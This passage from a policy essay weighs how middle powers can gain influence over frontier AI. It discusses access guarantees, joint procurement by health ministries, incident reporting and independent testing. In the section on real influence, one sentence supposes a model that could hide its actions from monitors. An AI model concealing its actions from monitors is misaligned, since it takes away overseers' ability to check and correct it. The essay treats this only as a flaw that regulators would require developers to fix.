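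However, the events of 2026 have shown how little a promise of access may be worth. The American restrictions in June and September came after the paper, and they affected allies as well as rivals. Song and colleagues do recommend fallback capacity for essential services. But a government that puts access above everything else will hesitate to ask a supplier for incident reports or outside tests, in case the supplier goes elsewhere. (The institute's major donors include the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing. The argument for access is reasonable without him, but the ranking deserves some scrutiny.)

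Access and safety need not compete. Britain, for example, offered testing in exchange for early access. Song and colleagues also advise governments to combine their demand so that suppliers take them seriously. Five health ministries negotiating one contract could ask for a lower price, notice of serious incidents within two days and a right to have their own experts test each new version. If they accepted a smaller discount to get the tests, they would be changing a growth decision because of risk.

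### What real influence would look like

The number of countries that sign a declaration is weak evidence of influence, because the easiest way to get more signatures is to ask less of the signatories. The fixes developers made after the British institute's tests are better evidence, but they were voluntary.

Stronger evidence for market power would be a case in which a country without frontier developers made an unwilling developer change a model for customers everywhere. For example, if the European Commission ordered a company to fix a model that could hide its actions from monitors, researchers could check whether the American version had the same fix. If the company had changed only its documents for European customers, the sceptics would be right about market power.

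Britain and the United States could sign an agreement guaranteeing the British institute early access to new models. Its value would become clear the next time the US government wanted to keep a model in the country. The clearest sign that the Manchester Compact had made a difference would be the United States or China making a commitment it had previously refused, such as letting foreign experts examine a model before its release. Even without either government, four or five countries could agree in 2027 to buy frontier systems for their public services only after the institute or a similar body had tested them, and could then reject one.
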